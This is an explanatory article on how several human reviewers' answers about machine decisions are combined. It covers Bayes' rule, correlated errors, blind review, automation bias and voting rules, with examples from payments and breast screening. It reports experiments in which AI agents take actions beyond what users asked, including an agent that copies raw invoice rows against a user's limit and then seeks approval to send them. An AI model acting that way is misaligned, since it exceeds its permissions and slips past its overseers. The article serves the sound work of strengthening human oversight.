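# Checking machine decisions with several human reviewers: combining answers, setting confidence thresholds and escalating

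## How a machine decision is checked by several people

To limit an automated system's errors, several people can review its output before it takes effect. The output may be a payment, a reading of an X-ray or a command that an AI agent is about to run. A fixed procedure combines the reviewers' separate answers into one verdict. Radiologists call this double reading, and bankers call it dual control or the four-eyes principle. No one reviewer's answer is supposed to settle the matter, so someone must decide in advance how many answers are enough and what to do when they conflict.

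Having several people check a machine decision is a form of human oversight of AI, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment or a rule calls for it. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations may divide this work, so that an operator watches single outputs while a domain expert reviews the borderline ones. Deciding how many people should look at one output, and how far to trust their combined answers, requires probability, though most of the calculations need only multiplication.

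### The loop

The procedure runs as a loop. An automated system proposes a machine decision, which is any output or action that people must check before it takes effect. A controller, which may be a program or a written procedure that an office follows, assigns the decision to a reviewer. The reviewer is a person who judges the decision and answers either approve (it is right) or flag (it is wrong).

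After each answer, the controller uses all the answers so far to estimate the probability that this decision is wrong, called the error probability. If it is below a low threshold, the controller lets the decision through, and if it is above a high threshold, the controller blocks it. If it is between the two, the controller asks another reviewer, then updates the error probability and checks it again. The stopping rule determines, after each answer, whether to settle the case or ask another reviewer. Escalation means passing on a case that the answers so far do not settle, either to more reviewers of the same kind or to more expert ones.

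Norway's breast screening programme works in much the same way, but the reviewers check mammograms instead of machine decisions. Two radiologists independently read every examination and score each breast from 1 to 5 (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to call the woman back. In 2024, 7.2 percent of examinations went to a meeting and 3.2 percent ended in a recall. A first reading took a median of 25 seconds, while a meeting takes about two minutes and occupies two or three radiologists.

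### The payments example

In this example, an AI system proposes payments for a company. The base error rate, the share of payments that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 10 percent. Each reviewer flags 80 percent of the wrong payments (the detection rate, or sensitivity in medical statistics) and 10 percent of the right ones (the false-alarm rate, or one minus the specificity). Executing a wrong payment costs the company 100, blocking a right one costs 10, and each review costs 1. These costs determine where the thresholds should lie but do not affect the probability that a payment is wrong.

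These are round numbers chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, but modellers make similar guesses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-aid payments, assumes that a reviewer corrects 80 percent of the real errors the AI has flagged, and also tries 60 and 100 percent.

Suppose one reviewer checks 1,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. They flag 80 of the wrong payments and 90 of the 900 right ones. The reviewer is right in nearly nine cases out of ten, but fewer than half of the 170 flags mark a real error, because right payments are so much more common that 10 percent of them outnumber 80 percent of the wrong ones. The reviewer approves the other 830 payments, of which 20, or 2.4 percent, are wrong.

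### Bayes' rule in odds form

Counting like this gets clumsy after the second answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, needs just one multiplication per answer if the controller works in odds. The odds are the chance that the payment is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, so a base error rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

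odds after the answer = odds before it × (chance of that answer if the payment is wrong ÷ chance of that answer if it is right)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. For a flag it is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8. For an approval it is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 2/9, because reviewers approve 20 percent of the wrong payments and 90 percent of the right ones. After one approval the odds are 1/9 × 2/9 = 2/81. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here gives 2/83, the same 2.4 percent as before.

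| Answers so far | Odds, wrong to right | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One approval | 2 to 81 | 2.4% |
| Two approvals | 4 to 729 | 0.55% |
| One flag | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| One flag, one approval | 16 to 81 | 16.5% |
| One flag, two approvals | 32 to 729 | 4.2% |
| Two flags, one approval | 128 to 81 | 61% |

The order of the answers makes no difference, but a flag counts for more than an approval. A flag multiplies the odds by 8, while an approval only divides them by 4.5, so a payment with one of each is more suspect than it was before anyone looked. Even a payment with two approvals and one flag is more suspect than one with a single approval and no flag. When two of three reviewers flag a payment, there is still a 39 percent chance that it is fine. Two reviewers who both checked all 1,000 payments would disagree on 194 of them.

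All of this assumes that reviewers err independently. The 0.55 percent after two approvals is correct only if the second reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong payments that the first one missed. If both miss a payment for the same reason, such as a forged invoice that would fool any reviewer, they have made a shared error, and the second approval adds little or nothing.

The rule also needs accurate values for each reviewer's two rates, which a company can estimate by mixing test items with known answers in among the real cases. The resulting error probabilities should be calibrated. For example, about 5 percent of the cases to which the controller gives an error probability of 5 percent should turn out to be wrong.

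### Where the procedure comes from

Banks had people check each other's payments long before any AI system proposed a payment. Under the dual-control rule in South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a customer's employee who initiates a payment cannot approve it, and a second person must do so once the amount reaches a set level. The bank waives this requirement if the business has no second approver. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist from the US federal deposit insurer, directs bank examiners to the bank's rules on who may initiate a transfer and who may approve it.

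Adding reviewers has not always prevented mistakes. In August 2020 Citigroup meant to pay $7.8 million of interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The bank used a "six-eye" procedure with a maker, a checker and an approver, and none of the three noticed the error, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. If three independent reviewers each missed one wrong payment in five, as in the payments example, all three would miss the same one once in 125 times. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, and that a third employee caught it 90 minutes after the transaction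 posted. These two cases don't show how many mistakes the same procedure stops, because stopped mistakes rarely make the news.

In medicine the clearest case is breast screening, where double reading is standard in most organised European programmes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for human readers, based on the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. If a recall by either of the two readers had counted as the verdict, the pair would have detected 55.7 percent of cancers and raised a false alarm for 8.7 percent of healthy women. Arbitration, the escalation step in which a further pair of readers settles contested cases, cut false alarms by more than half, to 3.5 percent, but also lowered detection to 48.0 percent. Both detection rates look low because the count includes cancers that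 came to light only in the three years or so after the screening.

Much of the mathematics for combining answers developed around paid crowd labelling. Researchers who needed thousands of labelled images or sentences to train machine-learning systems sent each item to several cheap, unreliable workers, then estimated the true label from their answers. The best-known marketplace was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and paid a few cents per task. Facebook later built a similar system for its content reviewers. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as Mechanical Turk's last day. From that date its workers are also no longer available in Amazon Augmented AI, a service through which companies set up human review. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46 percent of the workers were using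 AI to do the tasks, which casts doubt on how much of the work was still human.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human supplies training data. All of these roles now tend to fall on the user of an AI agent, who is usually one person. But the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone deploying the system acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The provision will apply to such systems from 2 December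 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### What one reviewer misses

A single careful reviewer would be simpler and cheaper, and in the payments example one approval cuts the error probability by three quarters, but reviewers tend to do worse than that when their performance is measured. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied twelve actions proposed by an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

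With a conventional approval prompt the volunteers let through 55 percent of the unsafe actions. With the best of four interfaces, which spelled out how earlier steps bore on the pending one, they let through 24 percent. Their detection rates were thus 45 and 76 percent, and their false-alarm rates 8 and 14 percent. (Most of the gain came from showing people more information. Whether the special layout beat a plain log of the same facts remained uncertain.)

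At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by roughly 5.4 under both interfaces, but an approval is stronger evidence under the better one. With a base error rate of 10 percent, Bayes' rule puts the probability of an error after one approval at 3 percent under the better interface, close to the payments example, and at 6 percent under the conventional prompt. Under the conventional prompt, it would take six independent approvals in a row to reach the level that two reach in the example. Applying the volunteers' rates here is only approximate, because half of their cases were unsafe and people may look less carefully when errors are rare.

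Inattention also weakens approvals more than flags. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* fully checked about 70 percent of their AI-drafted text, on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Suppose the payments reviewer likewise reads 70 percent of payments carefully and approves the rest unread. The detection rate falls from 80 to 56 percent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to 7 percent. A flag still multiplies the odds of an error by 8, but the error probability after an approval rises from 2.4 to 5 percent, and a controller that still uses the old rates will calculate it as 2.4 percent.

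Other experiments had similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action individually approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones, about 40 percent. Experts can also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted by the researchers. If a reviewer caught 30 percent of errors and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10 percent, an approval would lower the probability of error from 10 percent to 8 percent.

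## Asking reviewers so that their answers are independent

Together, reviewers can catch most errors even if each of them misses many, provided they miss different ones. Whether they miss different ones depends partly on the errors and partly on how the controller asks the question. The procedure's designer has to decide whether reviewers see the machine's answer, whether they approve it or give their own, whether they see what earlier reviewers said, and what evidence they work from.

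### What shared errors do

Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong payments in the example look right to everyone, perhaps because a skilled forger made the invoices. Reviewers catch each of the other 90 eight times in nine. Each reviewer therefore still flags 80 of the 100, and a company that tested its reviewers one at a time would notice nothing unusual. The false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent. Out of 1,000 payments, the numbers that collect n approvals in a row are:

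wrong payments with n approvals = 10 + 90 × (1/9)ⁿ

right payments with n approvals = 900 × (9/10)ⁿ

The error probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

| Approvals in a row | Wrong payments left | Right payments left | Error probability | Error probability if reviewers erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 729 | 1.50% | 0.55% |
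| 3 | 10.1 | 656 | 1.52% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 531 | 1.85% | 0.006% |

The second reviewer catches nearly all the ordinary errors that the first one missed. The remaining errors are almost all forgeries, which no reviewer flags. With further reviewers, the error probability rises slightly, because each one approves every forgery but flags one correct payment in ten, so forgeries make up a growing share of the approved payments. This rise depends on reviewers raising false alarms independently. If every reviewer flagged the same 90 correct payments, the error probability would settle at 1.2 percent. In either case, even a hundred approvals could not bring it below 1 percent.

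A controller that assumes independence multiplies the odds that a payment is wrong by 2/9 at every approval. After five approvals, its estimate is one wrong payment in about 17,000, roughly 300 times lower than the true figure of one in 54. The third, fourth and fifth rounds also achieve very little. Together they take about 2,000 reviews, catch one more wrong payment and flag 198 correct ones.

A payment with one flag and two approvals now has a slightly lower risk than one with three approvals (1.3 against 1.5 percent), because the flag rules out a forgery. This depends on the extreme assumption that nobody ever spots a forgery, but it is a reason not to treat unanimous approval as the best result.

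*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version for committees that decide by majority. As the committee grows, its chance of being wrong falls only as far as the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared circumstances make a case harder but each member is still more likely to be right than wrong, the majority still converges on the right answer, but more slowly. Adding reviewers therefore helps when a case is merely hard, but a case that misleads most reviewers needs a different kind of check.

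### How to measure dependence

The usual statistic for agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90 percent, but two graders who each pass 90 percent at random would agree on 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.44. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

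Kappa is a poor guide to shared errors, since two reviewers can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. In the payments example, kappa is 0.31 if the reviewers err independently and 0.36 when the ten forgeries are included. Few companies would notice that difference, but assuming independence would make the estimate after five approvals wrong by a factor of 300.

Correlating the errors themselves is better. For each case with a known right answer, the controller scores a reviewer 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then calculates the correlation between two reviewers' scores. Among the wrong payments alone, the correlation is 0 for independent reviewers and 0.44 with the forgeries. Across all 1,000 payments, it is only 0.08 with the forgeries, because most of the mistakes are independent false alarms on right payments. A company that cares about missed errors should therefore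 calculate the correlation on wrong cases separately.

From the average correlation r between pairs of reviewers, one can calculate an effective number of reviewers, meaning how many independent ones the panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation between reviewers of r = 0.44, five reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ r, or about 2.25. *Odds Law* points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reviewers are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

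The effective number is useful as a warning, but a controller shouldn't put it into Bayes' rule, because it matches the spread of the votes, not the chance of a unanimous mistake. Treating five approvals as 1.8 independent ones gives an error probability of 0.7 percent, less than half the true 1.85. For majority votes, the effective number can instead make the panel look less accurate than it is. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts it into the accuracy of a majority. For the five payments reviewers, this predicts that a majority flags 84 percent of the wrong payments, while a direct count gives 89. The effective number also depends on how errors are compared. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) obtained about two for a panel of 32 AI models on three datasets when they correlated right-or-wrong errors, but between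 4.2 and 6.5 when they measured how varied the errors were.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sets of short texts that 100 people had labelled, for example by whether one sentence follows from another. Ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. Nine AI models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 on the same texts. On one dataset, the models were wrong 9.1 percent of the time when all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if they were independent.

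The human figures are probably too favourable. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool for each text, so the estimate accounts for some texts being harder than others, but not for habits or training that particular colleagues share. The pool's majority label also served as the right answer, so a mistake most people made counted as correct.

Radiologists' misses overlap much more. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that a single radiologist found 63.9 percent of cancers on average, and that two radiologists who discussed their disagreements found 68.6 percent. If their misses had been independent, two readers would have found 87 percent. The second reader recovered 13 percent of the cancers that the first had missed, instead of 64 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 between their misses. The discussions explain little of this shortfall,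 as they threw out only one cancer that the first reader had spotted. But the count includes cancers that came to light between screenings, and some of those may not have been visible on the mammogram to any reviewer.

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* summarises a Dutch experiment with 100 chest X-rays in which one reader detected 33 percent of lung cancers and two readers working independently detected 46 percent. If a flag from either reader counted as a detection, the two would have detected 55 percent had their misses been uncorrelated. On the same assumption, the correlation between their misses was about 0.4, close to the one in the payments example.

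### Whether to show the machine's answer

Seeing the machine's answer can bias a reviewer in two ways. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received, and automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it. Both lower a single reviewer's detection rate, and in a panel they also create shared errors, because everyone sees the same wrong suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who corrected machine-made labels erred more systematically than people who labelled from scratch, and warns that agreement among such reviewers can overstate the quality of the result.

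Seeing a machine's suggestion can strongly affect a reviewer's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly for 80 and 20 percent. The right suggestions presumably helped, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy compared with reading unaided. Even so, two very experienced radiologists who were independent in every other respect would both be wrong on about 30 percent of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

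Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, could compare experts with their own unaided work. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

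An expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In their own statistical model, a variation on this measure, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first one, and more under time pressure. In about 7 percent of cases, a wrong AI estimate led the expert to abandon a correct first assessment. But the experts' estimates were better overall with the AI than without it, so hiding the machine's answer also has a drawback.

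One common remedy is to make reviewers answer before they see the machine's decision, and several experiments support it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the third case. In this and a second experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to pick out the ingredient in a dish with the most carbohydrate. Those who answered first did better when the AI was wrong, although they too sometimes followed it.

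A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall from 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings to 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and zero in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, as a further sign of malfunction. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

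The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, where the AI was always wrong, so they detected 58 percent of its errors there. In that block, those who had answered first scored 52 percent and the others scored 65 percent. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the groups did not differ overall, but it does not support the idea that answering first helps. Only six of the 48 physicians reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

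For anyone designing a controller, the most useful result is that the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated. Many of the physicians then abandoned those answers, possibly because their confidence in them fell sooner than their trust in the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's solution. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36 percent of the time even when they had been most confident.

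Answering first therefore protects the reviewer's first answer from the machine's influence, but not the final one. This may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments, since the people who judged first in the criminal cases did so before any advice was on the screen. A controller can record the blind answer, compare it with the machine's and flag any difference, without letting the reviewer withdraw the answer. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a procedure, but their data favour it over one in which the revised answer counts. It requires each reviewer to do the whole task, which takes longer than checking a suggestion. It also doesn't remove every shared error, since a person and a machine can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

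### Approving, or giving one's own answer

Many review screens let reviewers only confirm or modify the machine's assessment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend and asks officials to confirm or modify its assessment. Officials disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials aren't checking, but they can confirm an assessment on such a screen without forming their own view.

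Asking for the reviewer's own answer also means that inattention leads to more extra reviews but fewer undetected errors. A bored reviewer can approve every payment without reading it, and the controller will count each click as evidence that the payment is right. If reviewers must instead choose one of five labels without seeing the machine's choice, those who haven't read the case will usually pick a different label from the machine's. Suppose reviewers read 70 percent of cases, with the usual detection and false-alarm rates. If they have two buttons and approve the rest out of habit, the error probability after one approval is 5 percent, as before. If they have five labels and guess at random on the rest, it is 3.1 percent, but the false-alarm rate rises from 7 percent to 31 percent.

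A middle course is to ask reviewers for the right answer only when they flag an answer as wrong. This makes a flag more useful, but also more work than an approval. Beck and colleagues tested it with 2,784 online workers who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written the errors themselves. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy hardly changed. That is a bad trade when a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, as in the payments example. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference.

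Agreeing with the machine would take the same extra effort as disagreeing if every reviewer had to enter a value or choose a label in every case. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing AI applications in Singapore's public sector that works partly like this. Reviewers have to select a label and cannot simply approve or reject the AI's label, which is meant to reduce automation bias. Tan and colleagues did not test whether it does, and reviewers can still see the AI's suggestion, so someone in a hurry can copy it.

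For many machine decisions, a program can't simply compare the machine's answer with a reviewer's, because two good answers can look very different. Two good replies to a customer may have hardly a sentence in common, and different commands can achieve the same thing. In these cases, a controller can ask the reviewer for only the part that matters most. For a payment, the reviewer could enter the recipient and the amount from the invoice before seeing the proposed transfer. At Citigroup, someone who had to type in the total that should leave the bank might have noticed the mistake.

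### Whether to show earlier reviewers' answers

Seeing a colleague's answer can also anchor a reviewer. Suppose the second payments reviewer sees the first one's approval, copies it without looking a quarter of the time, and otherwise checks properly. Even without any forgeries, the error probability after two approvals is 1.1 percent instead of 0.55 percent.

In English breast screening, some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others do not. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two approaches using the records of 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, visibility made no difference.

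Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader had slightly fewer false alarms. Of the women they recalled after arbitration, 22.1 percent had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent at the other centres, while the share of cancers detected was about the same. Cooper and colleagues attribute the difference to second readers copying decisions to recall, because those cases then skip arbitration, which would have caught some of the false alarms. But the centres may have differed in other ways, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women at the centres where the second reader worked blind.

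Cooper and colleagues discuss a Dutch study of a programme that had no arbitration and recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. Blind reading detected 83.1 percent of cancers and open reading 75.5 percent, but blind reading also raised more false alarms. Independent reviewers disagree more often, and the benefit to a company depends on how it handles the disagreements. If each disagreement leads to a further review, the benefit may be fewer false alarms. If any flag blocks the decision, the benefit is more likely to be a higher detection rate.

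When two people review a case together, the second can add very little. In the Dutch chest X-ray experiment, two readers working side by side detected 37 percent of cancers, compared with 46 percent for two working separately and 33 percent for one alone. However, the pair working together raised fewer false alarms than the pair working separately.

Showing reviewers earlier answers may still be worthwhile when the hard part is finding something small. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes four radiologists who read lung-screening scans with and without a radiographer's marks. With the marks, they found 90.8 percent of the abnormalities on average, up from 77.5 percent, but false detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. These figures compare two people's work with one person's, so they don't show whether a controller could have done as well by collecting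 the two sets of marks separately and combining them.

A controller can get some of both benefits by collecting blind answers first and revealing them to the reviewers only if the answers conflict. The controller enters the blind answers into Bayes' rule as separate pieces of evidence. What reviewers say after that can help settle the case, but the controller should not count it as another independent answer.

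### What evidence to supply, and to whom

Hiding reviewers' answers from each other stops copying, but reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same errors. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. If the two kinds of error were equally common, two such workers checking separately would both miss 25 percent of all errors, compared with 19 percent for two workers with the same average detection rate whose misses were independent.

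Reviewers seem to gain more from facts that they can check against the decision than from the machine's reasons for it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time, with either more or less explanation. With more explanation, they followed right advice more often (77 percent of the time, versus 68) but rejected wrong advice less often (35 percent, versus 44). An approval multiplied the odds that the advice was wrong by about 0.83 in both cases, so the explanations made people more willing to agree without making their agreement more informative. By contrast, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught far more unsafe actions when they saw how the agent's earlier steps affected the pending one.

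Choosing reviewers with varied backgrounds may reduce shared misunderstandings, though the evidence is indirect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, so members of a panel made up entirely of enthusiasts would all tend to miss more errors. In the mammography study with eight radiologists, two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected. Their greater skill could explain this as much as their different training.

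Li and colleagues took panels of the most accurate AI models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The panel's effective number rose by 25 to 56 percent, and its accuracy rose slightly too. Human panels may not respond the same way, but the result shows that choosing the best individuals may not produce the best panel.

Giving reviewers different evidence helps them catch errors like the forged invoices. Suppose two payments reviewers have approved a payment based on the invoice, leaving an error probability of 1.5 percent. A third reviewer doesn't see the invoice but telephones the supplier on a known number. This check catches 80 percent of wrong payments, including those based on forgeries, with the usual false-alarm rate. The third approval then lowers the error probability to 0.34 percent. Even a telephone check that caught only half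 of the wrong payments would lower it to 0.84 percent, whereas adding any number of good reviewers who saw only the same invoice would leave it at 1.5 percent.

None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, and it can hide errors that are visible only to someone who sees everything. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, one reviewer might see only the agent copying rows into a file and another only the request to send that file, and each could reasonably approve. At least one reviewer therefore needs the whole record, while the others work from sources that the machine did not use or produce.

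## Voting rules: majority, unanimity and weighted votes

Once the reviewers have answered separately, the controller has to combine their approvals and flags into one verdict. Bayes' rule does this if the controller knows the base error rate and each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. Many organisations have never measured these rates, so they count votes instead. They may follow the majority, block whatever any reviewer flags, or give some reviewers' votes more weight.

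### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out in modern terms, covers a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the (odd) number of voters grows, approaching 100 percent accuracy. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, so a single voter does best, as MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* notes.

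With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

accuracy of a majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For voters who are right 70 percent of the time, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78 percent.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
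| 90% | 97% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

Reviewers' errors are not independent when, for example, the same forged invoice fools everyone. The accuracy assumption can also fail, even when reviewers look very accurate overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the theorem in which a judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when innocent. For reviewers, this means a detection rate above 50 percent and a false-alarm rate below 50 percent.

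The volunteers who used the conventional approval prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment didn't meet this condition, as they flagged only 45 percent of unsafe actions (and 8 percent of safe ones). If 10 percent of actions were unsafe, one such volunteer would be right 87 percent of the time. A majority of 11 independent ones would be right 94 percent of the time, because it would raise almost no false alarms, but it would catch only 37 percent of the unsafe actions. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would think the extra reviewers were helping, even though more unsafe actions got through than with one reviewer.

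### Majority, unanimity and one flag blocks

In the example, three independent reviewers now check each of the 1,000 payments, 100 of which are wrong. The controller can block a payment when at least one, at least two or all three reviewers flag it. Letting a wrong payment through costs 100, and blocking a correct one costs 10.

| Rule | Wrong payments let through | Right payments blocked | Cost of errors |
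|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 20 | 90 | 2,900 |
| One flag out of three blocks | 0.8 | 244 | 2,519 |
| Two flags out of three block (majority) | 10.4 | 25 | 1,292 |
| Only three flags block | 48.8 | 0.9 | 4,889 |

If three reviewers work independently, and each misses 20 percent of wrong payments and approves 90 percent of correct ones, the results depend on how many flags it takes to block a payment. When one flag is enough, a wrong payment gets through only if all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). However, a correct payment gets the three approvals it needs only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The term "unanimity" is ambiguous because it can mean that all reviewers must approve a payment to release it, which lets through the fewest errors, or that all must flag it to block it, which lets through the most.

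Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared three forms of organisation in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it, so one flag blocks it. Citigroup's maker, checker and approver formed a hierarchy. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an entrepreneur can take an idea to one investor after another until one says yes. A committee votes and can set how many votes a project needs.

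Adding reviewers affects the three forms differently. With five payments reviewers instead of three, a hierarchy blocks 369 right payments and a polyarchy lets through 67 wrong ones. Each reduces one kind of error but makes more of the other. A majority of five makes fewer errors of both kinds than a majority of three, letting through 5.8 wrong payments and blocking 7.7 right ones.

The majority rule is the cheapest of the three-reviewer rules in the table when a wrong payment costs 100, but blocking a payment on one flag would be cheaper if a wrong payment cost more than about 228. Sah and Stiglitz also worked out the best level of consensus for a committee, which need not be a simple majority. For example, a committee of five that blocks a payment on two flags lets through 0.7 wrong payments and blocks 73 right ones. Both figures are lower than with three reviewers and a one-flag rule,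 though the company pays for two more reviews per payment.

Each review costs 1, which is enough to change the ranking. With three reviews of every payment, the majority rule costs 4,292 in total, compared with 3,900 for a single reviewer. However, the third review can't change the result when the first two reviewers agree, as they do on 806 of the 1,000 payments. Skipping the third review for those payments reduces the majority rule's total cost to 3,486.

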